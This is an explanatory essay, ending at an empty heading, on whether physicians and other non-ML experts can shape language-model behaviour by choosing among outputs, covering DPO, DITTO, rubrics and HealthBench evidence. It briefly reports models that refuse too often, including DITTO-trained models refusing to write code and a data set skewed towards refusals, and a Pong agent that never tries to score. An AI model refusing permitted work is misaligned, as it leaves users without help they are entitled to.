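# Can domain experts without machine-learning skill specify a model's behaviour by choosing among its outputs?

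## What it means to specify behaviour by choosing

A large language model is a program that produces text, and the company that builds it settles much of its behaviour during training. To specify different behaviour for a particular job, someone has to put that behaviour into a form that further training or the model's instructions can use. The people who recognise good work in that job, such as physicians or lawyers, mostly do not know how to train a model. One proposal is to show them several possible outputs and use their picks to train or select the model. In this setting, a domain expert is someone skilled in the field where the model is used but not in machine learning. A candidate is one of the outputs on offer, and a choice is the selection of one candidate over the others shown with it.

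### Four things an expert can supply

A primary care physician might want a model to draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's online portal. The physician would edit each draft before sending it. Hospitals are already trying this. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients and had occasional concerns about the clinical advice, so a human has to review each draft before it is sent.

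Without adaptation, models do not write the way clinicians do. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while unadapted models did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. Clinicians also differ from one another. When one physician and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages, using a colleague's reply as a draft would have saved the clinician only about 24% of the editing. Our physician therefore has something to specify, and there are four ways to do it.

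The physician could write replies to serve as demonstrations, which are examples of the desired output that a person has written or corrected. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce these examples. Seegmiller and colleagues got 144,000 demonstrations from real exchanges in the hospital's records, so they didn't have to ask anyone to write new ones.

The physician could instead write instructions. Thirteen physicians and nurses helped the same team identify eight themes of a good reply, including empathy, questions about symptoms, and a backup plan in case things get worse. The team then added a short explanation of each theme to the model's prompt.

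Experts can also label existing material. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025), one physician sorted 2,400 patient messages by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer. Labels like these suit a sorting task but don't show how a reply should read.

Finally, the physician could choose among the model's outputs. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a model that grades psychiatric consultations. Where the model is unsure, a clinician sees five candidate gradings, each a score with a rationale, and picks the one that best fits the consultation. Every candidate with the same score as the pick then counts as chosen, and the rest count as rejected. One pick therefore yields several training pairs, but every other rationale with that score also counts as chosen, even if the clinician picked the candidate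 for its rationale.

These inputs can affect the same behaviour very differently. In the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, explaining the themes in the prompt raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%, while training on the 144,000 demonstrations left it at 2%. A likely reason is that busy clinicians wrote those replies during the working day. In a sample of 300 replies from the same portal, only about 5% asked about symptoms. A further round of training on 8,000 pairs of better and worse replies brought the share to 29%. However, another AI model, not clinicians choosing between replies, made the pairs by adding themes to drafts or removing them. The 29% therefore measures what pairs can convey when somebody already knows the rule behind them.

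All four routes leave work that the physician cannot do alone. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, describe this work as translation. The expert gives feedback, and a machine-learning practitioner turns it into a change to the data, the training objective or the range of models considered. Their example is a public official who asks that a project's chance of funding rise with the population it serves. The practitioner can meet that request through any of the three kinds of change.

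| What the expert supplies | The part that needs domain skill | The part that needs machine-learning skill |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Writing or correcting good replies | Formatting them, deciding how many and for which cases, training |
| Instructions | Stating what a good reply contains | Trying out wordings against the model's actual output |
| Labels | Judging each message | Defining the categories, balancing them, training |
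| Choices | Recognising the better candidate | Generating the candidates, turning picks into pairs, training |

Whatever form the expert's input takes, checking the result requires the expert to judge the model's new replies and someone with machine-learning skill to hold back test cases so that the comparison is fair.

The work in the machine-learning column is partly clerical, but it is not trivial. OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* requires one line in a file for each choice, containing the prompt, the preferred output and the non-preferred one. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten demonstrations and recommends starting with fifty good ones. If fifty have no effect, it recommends rethinking the task before adding more. Coverage is easier to get wrong. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives the example of a data set in which 60% of the answers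 are refusals when only 5% should be, which is likely to produce a model that refuses far too often. A physician who supplied only the difficult messages because they were more interesting could make the same kind of mistake.

Someone also has to choose the training settings. AWS's *DPO*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, lists eighteen settings for one common form of training on choices and marks seventeen as required, though the sample code sets only five. Savage and colleagues divided each of their data sets into four parts, for training, monitoring, selection and final testing, and tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model). For their simplest task, a thousand steps of training on pairs took 50 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for demonstrations. At least one source of outside help is closing. According to OpenAI's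 *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027.

### From a choice to a changed model

Suppose a patient writes that her eyes have itched for weeks and asks whether to stay on her usual allergy medicine. The model produces two replies. Reply A asks what she has tried and whether she has other symptoms. Reply B recommends a stronger medicine straight away. A physician picks reply A, and a file now holds the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected one. The model changes only later, during preference fine-tuning, which is further training that makes chosen outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely.

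The two usual methods both start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that predicts choices from scores. Each candidate has a score, r, and the probability of a choice depends on the gap between two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that the physician picks A 73% of the time, since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of two points it is 88%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the prediction.

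Nobody observes these scores, so training has to infer them. In the older method, developers train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people would like an output. Its scores are poor at first, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable under the formula. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its probability under the formula. If A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when someone picks A and 1.31 when someone picks B, so unlikely choices change the scores most. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards replies with high scores, with a deduction for moving too far from the original model.

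This is how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. Their data sets had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 on which contractors ranked the model's outputs. A further 31,000 prompts needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs at that stage.

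Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model on the pairs directly, by making this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

Loss = −average of log σ( β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

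- x is the prompt, here the patient's message.
- π(chosen | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen reply, and π(rejected | x) is the same for the rejected one.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each fraction therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a reply. The logarithm of the fraction is zero if nothing has changed.
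- β is a number that someone must set. It controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour, and a higher value is more conservative.
- σ is the Bradley-Terry curve from above, 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which turns a gap into a probability.
- The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss large when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, and the average runs over all recorded choices.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of reply A and halves that of reply B, the gap inside the brackets becomes 0.14, σ gives 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is weighted more heavily for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the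 model can degenerate without that weighting.

The reward model can be dropped because the language model's own shift in probability serves as the score. Under the older method's objective, the best possible model gives each reply its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both candidates answer the same prompt, so this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression in the loss.

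### What people choose among, and who chooses

The physician above chose between single outputs. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries did the same, making 26,804 choices between the answers of 13 models. The study used these choices to evaluate the models, not to train one. A choice between outputs is concrete, but it settles only one case, and training has to extend it to messages that nobody has looked at.

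People can also choose between descriptions of behaviour. Participants in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared two "constitutions" for a chatbot, which are lists of principles such as answering the user's specific request directly. A description covers many cases at once, but the chooser has to imagine what it would lead to. A physician and a software developer may well picture different replies under "provide detailed informative content".

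The candidates may also be finished models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes training a small set of models so that, however a user weighs the goals, at least one model is close to the best available. Users who cannot state their weights could then choose from the set as presets. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) starts from a large pool of existing models and narrows it using the user's feedback, such as a request for a cheaper model. A model chosen in either way needs no further training, and the chooser sees its real behaviour, though only on the prompts they try.

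One experiment asked participants to judge both single outputs and finished models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to people who had rated single responses two years before and used those ratings to train two new models. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, typed a prompt, saw one response from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which, and ranked them.

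These participants came from an online panel and were lay choosers, meaning people with neither domain skill nor machine-learning skill for the task. InstructGPT's contractors were closer to this group than to our physician. Research papers often use one word for lay choosers and domain experts, since neither can train a model, but the difference matters when the candidates differ in substance. A lay chooser can tell which reply about itchy eyes is kinder or easier to read, but judging whether the stronger medicine in reply B is safe for this patient takes medical knowledge. Most studies of choosing tested lay people or students, so applying their results to a practising physician requires extrapolation.

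### Consistency, and three views of the proposal

Choices are useful only if they are somewhat consistent, whoever makes them. Repeat agreement is how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same candidates again. A person's preferences are transitive if a preference for A over B and B over C means the person also prefers A to C. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people make the same choice from the same candidates.

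The Bradley-Terry formula allows for people who vary in their choices between the same two outputs, but not for people whose preferences run in a circle. If two outputs' scores differ by one point and the picks are independent, a person shown the pair twice would make the same choice only about 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared), and the scores could still be exactly right. But if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, so no set of scores fits a person who steadily picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

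Disagreement between people causes problems when a model is trained on their pooled choices. If half the physicians in a practice want reply A and half want reply B, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is zero, and the trained model suits neither half. OpenAI gives a similar warning about demonstrations, saying that if people agree on only 70% of the passages to extract from a text, the model will probably not do better than that. High agreement doesn't guarantee quality either, since a physician who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent even when the shorter one is better.

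There are three main views of this proposal. The first is that choosing takes less skill than writing, so a domain expert can specify behaviour by choosing even where writing good examples would be too hard or too slow. The second is that experts should instead write demonstrations, instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria for grading outputs), because a choice doesn't include the reasons for it. The third is that choosing works only when someone designs the choices well, for instance so that each answer rules out as many wrong candidate programs as possible.

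## The case that choosing needs less skill than writing

Researchers often state the case for choosing in a sentence or two. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a typical version: choosing is much easier than writing demonstrations, and people can even judge outputs that are better than the ones they would write. Spelled out for a domain expert, the argument has four premises:

1. Recognising a good output is easier than producing one.
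2. Choosing requires no knowledge of how training works.
3. Choices carry standards that people cannot put into words.
4. A choice costs less time than a written example.

Some of these could be true without the others. For example, an expert might find it easy both to recognise good work and to describe it, in which case written instructions would be enough.

### Teaching simulated robots by comparison

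In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. They also wanted people without machine-learning skill to be able to teach these systems.

Researchers training systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games asked contractors to compare clips of the systems' behaviour, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one or answered "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random. They trained the system to score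 higher under the reward model, and the contractor then compared clips of its newer behaviour.

Each of the eight robot tasks took 700 choices, and each of the seven games took 5,500. The average choice took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. On the robot tasks, training on 700 choices nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. Human choices were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. Results were worse on the games. On Qbert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

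Laypeople hired as contractors made the choices, except on two robot tasks where one of the researchers did. Their instructions were brief but specific. For a hopping robot, the researchers told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. For the games, the contractors first played for five minutes and received a list of what counted as good and bad play. On a robot called Ant, human choices produced much better results than the program's, apparently because the researchers had told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The contractors were therefore applying a standard that the researchers had already put into words.

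The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a robot that does backflips, a behaviour with no obvious scoring formula. It took 900 choices and less than an hour, but the researchers made those choices themselves. The experiments show that a person can quickly convey a goal to a system by choosing, but not that a person without machine-learning skill can convey a goal of their own.

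### Is recognising easier than producing?

There are good general reasons to expect choosing to need less skill than writing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that cognitive scientists have long distinguished remembering a name from picking it out of a list. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal explanation, which is that judging something doesn't require searching the vast space of possibilities that producing it does. By this reasoning, the gap should be wider in creative work, where an output has to be both good and new.

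In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the premise on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. The questions were multiple-choice and mostly came from Chinese school, university and civil service exams. Participants either answered a question from scratch or compared two other people's worked answers before answering.

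| Task | Correct when answering | Correct when judging two answers | Minutes to answer | Minutes to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 16.3 | 15.5 |

Judging was more accurate than answering from scratch on every task. Part of the gain may come from pooling, since a judge starts with two other people's finished work. In mathematics, a majority vote of five people who each answered from scratch got 82%, about the same as one judge. But the judges' choices clearly improved accuracy too, because picking one of the two answers at random would have given only 66%.

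The same people then judged answers from an AI model on questions that were too hard for most of them. On their own they got 44% of the mathematics questions right, the stronger of two models got 63%, and people judging that model's answers got 69%. On an English test for language students, the figures were 34%, 66% and 67%. This supports the survey's claim that people can make use of work well above their own level, but most of the improvement came from the model. Human judgement added six points in mathematics and one in English. Domain experts choosing within their own field might add more than these laypeople did.

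Meta's experience with Llama 2 also supports this view. According to *Llama 2* (2023), trained annotators first wrote a few thousand demonstrations of safe replies. Soon the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations and had annotators choose among the model's replies instead. However, the annotators had good candidates to choose from partly because somebody had written demonstrations first.

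Recognising a good answer can be harder than writing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. A writer needs only one of them, while a checker may have to decide whether an unfamiliar, borderline answer is acceptable. Patient messages often allow many good replies. A physician could write a safe, ordinary reply about itchy eyes in a minute, but might need longer to decide whether an unusual treatment in a model's reply is safe for the patient.

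The same paper shows that picking the right answer from a set is strictly easier than checking whether a single answer is right. This helps the case for choosing, but choosing is easier partly because it establishes less. A physician can see that reply A is better than reply B without determining whether reply A is safe.

People also miss faults in work they are qualified to judge. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional software developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Because they use the model in a field they are skilled in, these developers resemble our physician more than exam-takers do. But they were accepting code, not choosing between candidates, and the survey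 measured how many developers had ever made this mistake, not how often they made it. Developers who read the code carefully reported fewer accepted bugs.

Choosing may get harder as models improve. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) states the premise that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Yet its human labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' outputs and in over 30% of the strongest models'. This may be only because better models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may also be harder to see. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected choices on a large scale, even trained annotators often could not say with confidence which of two responses was better.

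The premise seems strongest where the expert can notice a fault or a virtue just by reading the output, such as a missing question about symptoms. It is weaker where the expert would have to work through the problem to see what is wrong.

### What the chooser doesn't need to know

Choosing among a model's outputs doesn't require knowing how the model is trained. The contractors whose choices trained the robots were unfamiliar with the algorithm, and the training still worked.

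Writing instructions for a model seems to demand more skill than choosing among its outputs. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined how people without AI expertise try and fail to design prompts. Latif and colleagues, reviewing this and later work, write that people can't foresee how a model will interpret their words and, without a reference answer to compare against, lose track of which changes helped. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled study in which 120 beginning programmers at three academic institutions struggled both to write prompts and to edit them. Beginners also lack domain skill, so some of their trouble may come from not knowing what good code looks like, a problem a physician wouldn't have with patient messages.

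Choosing avoids the wording problem, but someone still has to decide what to train on and when the model is good enough. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues studied how people without formal training in machine learning make those decisions. They interviewed 14 such people, including a botanist, an artist and a clinical researcher, and also 10 consultants whom some of the 14 had hired. They surveyed another 98 people. Most participants knew their subject well, and most were software engineers.

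Almost all of them treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. None mentioned overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on anything new, and some put a model into use as soon as the percentage looked good. When a model did poorly, most knew no remedy except adding more data. The consultants, by contrast, spent up to two months choosing a problem that was worth solving and could be solved, started from a simple model, and monitored it for weeks once it was in use.

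These participants built their own models. A service that handles the training could prevent many of their mistakes, but somebody would still have to hold back test cases. The interviewees also trusted their models more than the consultants did, and the consultants thought clients' trust depended on how involved the clients had been in building the model. People tend to be more comfortable with methods that use their judgements, so a physician who has made several hundred choices may trust the model more than its replies justify.

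Yang and colleagues suggest that users help check the model by picking, before any training, examples that the finished model must get right. The software warns them if the selection is lopsided, for instance if it contains only positive cases. A physician could do this with patient messages, using the same judgement as when choosing among outputs.

Someone also needs to know enough about training to see that the choosing should continue as the system changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start, using simulated choosers, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies became very long.

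### Standards that are hard to put into words

A physician may sense that a reply will alarm a patient without being able to say which phrase is the problem. Training on choices is supposed to help in such cases. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) repeats a common description of the method as suited to intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate."

It is hard to tell whether people cannot express a standard or just haven't expressed it yet. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis, which could mean that they follow the professional game or that they want to improve their own serve. In the paper's experiments, 388 participants, mostly lay people from an online panel, had five minutes to convey their preferences. Depending on their group, they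 wrote a prompt, labelled examples or answered questions from GPT-4. The model then predicted their decisions on new cases about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses are valid.

Participants often conveyed more by answering the model's questions than by writing a prompt or labelling examples. They also reported less effort, and the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This supports the claim that people leave out much when they write unaided. But some of the questions were open-ended, so participants could put at least part of what was missing into words when asked.

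The most detailed evidence from practising domain experts comes from finance. In June 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines and the hedge fund Bridgewater reported an attempt to teach a model which documents investors should read. The account is in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater also published under the same title. It covers six tasks:

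- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- deciding whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
- telling purely recurring research documents from those that also contain one-off analysis, and finding where that analysis ends
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
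- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email

Investors find these tasks trivial but get stuck when they try to explain their decisions. For example, they would skip an article about Donald Trump insisting that Greenland is his but read one about share prices falling after he threatened China with new tariffs, even though both articles combine geopolitics and finance.

The team first tried instructions. Given only a bare statement of each task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy against the investors' own answers. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and suggested reframing some tasks. For example, an article about a small company's share offering is relevant to finance but doesn't interest a macroeconomic investor, so the models now sorted articles into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". These changes raised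 accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation added nothing. The best of these models reached 78.2%, below the 80% that investors expected from a system they could trust in daily work.

The team then bought training labels from vendors whose workers had no investing expertise, and models trained on those labels did poorly because many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. The team used this procedure to clean the training data and kept a separate set of documents for the final test.

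This saves a lot of expert time, but if the vendors' workers consistently made the same mistake, the model could learn it and give the same answers, so no investor would see those cases.

The team trained Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 73.5% with a standard form of reinforcement learning, and to 84.7% with the final method. The final model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best commercial model tested and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The final method alternated between tasks from one batch of training data to the next, used a different loss, and penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. The investors didn't need to understand training, but somebody had to, because with the standard method the model would have been less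 accurate than the best commercial model with a good prompt.

Written guidance raised accuracy by about 25 points, but the trained model finished 6.5 points above the best prompted one. This is some reason to think that expert judgements can convey more than expert instructions do. These results came from different models, so the 6.5 points are only a rough guide to what the investors could not put into words. The newest OpenAI model mentioned is GPT 5.4, and later models may do better with the same prompts.

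The source is also a reason for caution. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service the team used. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from an internal evaluation and that both companies have an interest in the result. The companies do not report how many investors took part or how often they agreed with one another.

Most importantly, the investors labelled documents rather than choosing among a model's outputs. An investor who marks an article "irrelevant" supplies the correct answer, which for a sorting task is in effect a very short demonstration. The case supports the premise that judgements can convey standards that people struggle to put into words. It doesn't show that choosing between two written replies would also convey those standards, or that it would take less time than writing a reply.

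### How much time a choice saves

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices for the robots took about five hours of work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. But each clip lasted only a second or two, and the contractors knew exactly what to look for.

Written answers take longer to compare. In the study by Wen and colleagues, judging two worked solutions in mathematics took as long as solving the problem. Judging saved the most time in Chinese reading, about four minutes out of eighteen, and saved less than a minute and a half on the other three tasks. Exam questions are probably an unfavourable case, because a judge has to work out which answer is right. Deciding which of two replies to a patient is kinder should be much quicker than writing a kind reply, but checking whether the medical advice in each is safe might not be. The developers studied by Latif and colleagues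 said that checking AI-written code used up much of the time they had saved by not writing it.

Demonstrations may need no new writing, as with the hospital replies that Seegmiller and colleagues reused. When someone has to write them, whether choosing saves time depends on how much the model learns from each demonstration and each choice. Suppose a physician needs 30 seconds to choose between two replies and five minutes to write one. Choosing then saves time only if the model learns less from one written reply than from ten choices. That may be true for some behaviours, but in at least one experiment a few demonstrations worked better than hundreds of choices.

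## The case that experts should write examples, instructions or grading criteria

The second view relies on skills that domain experts already have. A physician who can't train a model still writes to patients every day. Writing a good answer in one's own field requires no machine-learning skill, and someone else can do the training. Proponents also argue, for two separate reasons, that experts convey more by writing than by choosing among outputs.

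One argument for having experts write is that writing can convey more information than choosing. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a choice among five conveys at most 2.3 bits. A written reply to the patient with itchy eyes shows how to open, what to ask, how much to explain and when to stop. Another argument is that experts can put their reasons in writing. A physician who picks reply A may like its question about symptoms or just its tone, but the training file records only the pick. A physician who liked the question could make that clear by writing "ask about other symptoms before recommending a medicine".

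These arguments support different kinds of writing. A demonstration contains a lot of information but, like a choice, doesn't give the expert's reasons. For example, it doesn't show that the question about symptoms is essential and the friendly sign-off is optional. Instructions and rubrics state what matters but show less of the finished reply.

### Many training pairs from four demonstrations

The most direct evidence for demonstrations comes from Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Their method, DITTO, assumes that an example a person has written is better than anything the model produces for the same task. Software can then make pairs of chosen and rejected outputs without asking anyone to choose:

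1. The model trains briefly on the demonstrations, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
2. It writes several outputs of its own for each demonstrated task.
3. The software pairs the demonstrations with these outputs, always recording the demonstration as chosen and the model's output as rejected.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs.
5. The updated model writes new outputs, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

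With four demonstrations and ten outputs for each, every round yields 40 new pairs without further human work. Of the training pairs, 70% compare a demonstration with the model's current output and 20% compare one with output from an earlier round. The remaining 10% rank newer outputs above older ones, which assumes that the model improves each round. It usually did, but this isn't guaranteed.

Shaikh and colleagues tried the method on 16 people recruited through Twitter, many of them doctoral students accustomed to prompting language models. Each participant named four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five systems without knowing which system had written each one.

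| What the participant supplied | What the system did with it | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | GPT-4 wrote the email | 27.3% |
| A prompt, revised over several attempts | GPT-4 followed the prompt | 46.9% |
| Four demonstrations | GPT-4 saw them in its prompt | 51.6% |
| Four demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| Four demonstrations | DITTO training of Mistral 7B | 68.8% |

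DITTO won even though it started from a weaker model, Mistral 7B, which is much smaller than GPT-4. The participants were also skilled at prompting, which should have helped the prompts they wrote themselves. However, they were writing emails in their own style, not specifying professional work as domain experts.

### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

The same paper compares demonstrations with choices directly. One member of the team wrote four demonstrations and also made 500 choices between outputs of the original Mistral 7B. Training on all 500 choices did not get the model to behave as demonstrated. Choices helped more when the outputs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. At the speeds assumed earlier for a physician, 500 choices would take more than four hours, while four demonstrations would take 20 minutes.

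The likely explanation is that both candidates in a pair were far from what the chooser wanted. Picking the less stilted of two stilted emails doesn't show the model what a natural one looks like. DITTO also trains on pairs, so training on pairs wasn't itself the problem.

This is one person's result, on one small model from 2023, and the comparison used only 20 pairs of outputs at each step. The choices were also at a disadvantage because the candidates all came from a fixed model, while DITTO drew fresh outputs from the model as it improved. In a separate test on the writing of ten authors, with GPT-4 as judge, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when it used only outputs sampled at the start. Choosing does not require a fixed model, though. The contractors who taught Christiano's simulated robots kept comparing newer behaviour as training went on, and choices collected that way might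 have done better here too.

Demonstrations also pass on whatever their writers did, including shortcuts, as the busy clinicians' replies from the hospital portal probably did. Four carefully written replies may therefore specify the physician's standards better than thousands taken from the records. As a side effect, models trained with DITTO often refused to write code, though the team could avoid this by using the specialised model only for the tasks it was trained on.

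### Grading criteria written by physicians

In a rubric, the expert states what a good answer contains. The main medical example is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians took part in the project. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria describing what a reply should or shouldn't contain. A sample of 500 conversations had about 11 criteria each. Physicians also agreed on 34 criteria that apply across many conversations.

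*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model checks separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose a physician writes three criteria for the message about itchy eyes. Asking what the patient has tried earns 6 points, naming warning signs such as blurred vision earns 8, and recommending a stronger medicine without asking anything loses 7. The positive points add up to 14. Reply A, which asks what she has tried but doesn't mention warning signs, scores 6/14, or 43%. Reply B, which only recommends the stronger medicine, scores −7/14, or −50%. Anyone who reads the rubric, including the physician, can see why A scored higher.

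Written criteria can be used to grade replies produced later. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. About 85% of the 41,180 criteria belonged to a particular conversation, and about 70% described content to include rather than avoid. To use recorded choices between old replies for grading new ones, someone first has to train a reward model on many such choices, and that model may misjudge the new replies.

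Physicians don't always agree on whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They agreed in the other 77.5%, but two people marking criteria as met at random, at the physicians' rate of 77%, would agree about 65% of the time. OpenAI's grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another.

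Very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians disagreed more often about borderline replies, and the odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Supplying the missing facts might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. The analysis covers only the 34 shared criteria, and physicians may agree more about criteria written for a single case.

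### What a rubric fails to catch

A rubric works best on faults its author expected. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one clinical error into an otherwise unchanged reply, and graded both versions with the same rubric. A panel of 12 reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked a sample and said in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

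The most common result was a tie between the original and the flawed version. If a tie counts as half a win, HealthBench's rubrics scored the original higher only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional, a harder set of clinicians' questions, has only about two criteria per question, and its rubrics did little better than chance.

Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though reviewers strongly agreed that dosing errors mattered. A physician writing criteria in advance can't list every wrong number a model might produce. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, experts write 30 criteria for every case, but extra criteria help only if one of them names the fact the model got wrong. When Farrow and colleagues told the grader which kinds of error to look for, it caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments,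 but it also often flagged real studies, especially recent ones, as invented.

This is a serious weakness, but Farrow and colleagues didn't test whether physicians choosing between the two versions would have spotted the errors. A physician comparing the versions might notice that only the dose differs. In ordinary use, the two outputs would differ in many other ways, so a wrong dose would be easier to miss.

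One remedy is to keep adding criteria as the model changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes software that compares responses during training and turns newly found faults or strengths into criteria. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher on some tests than models trained only on human-written criteria.

### Training on rubrics

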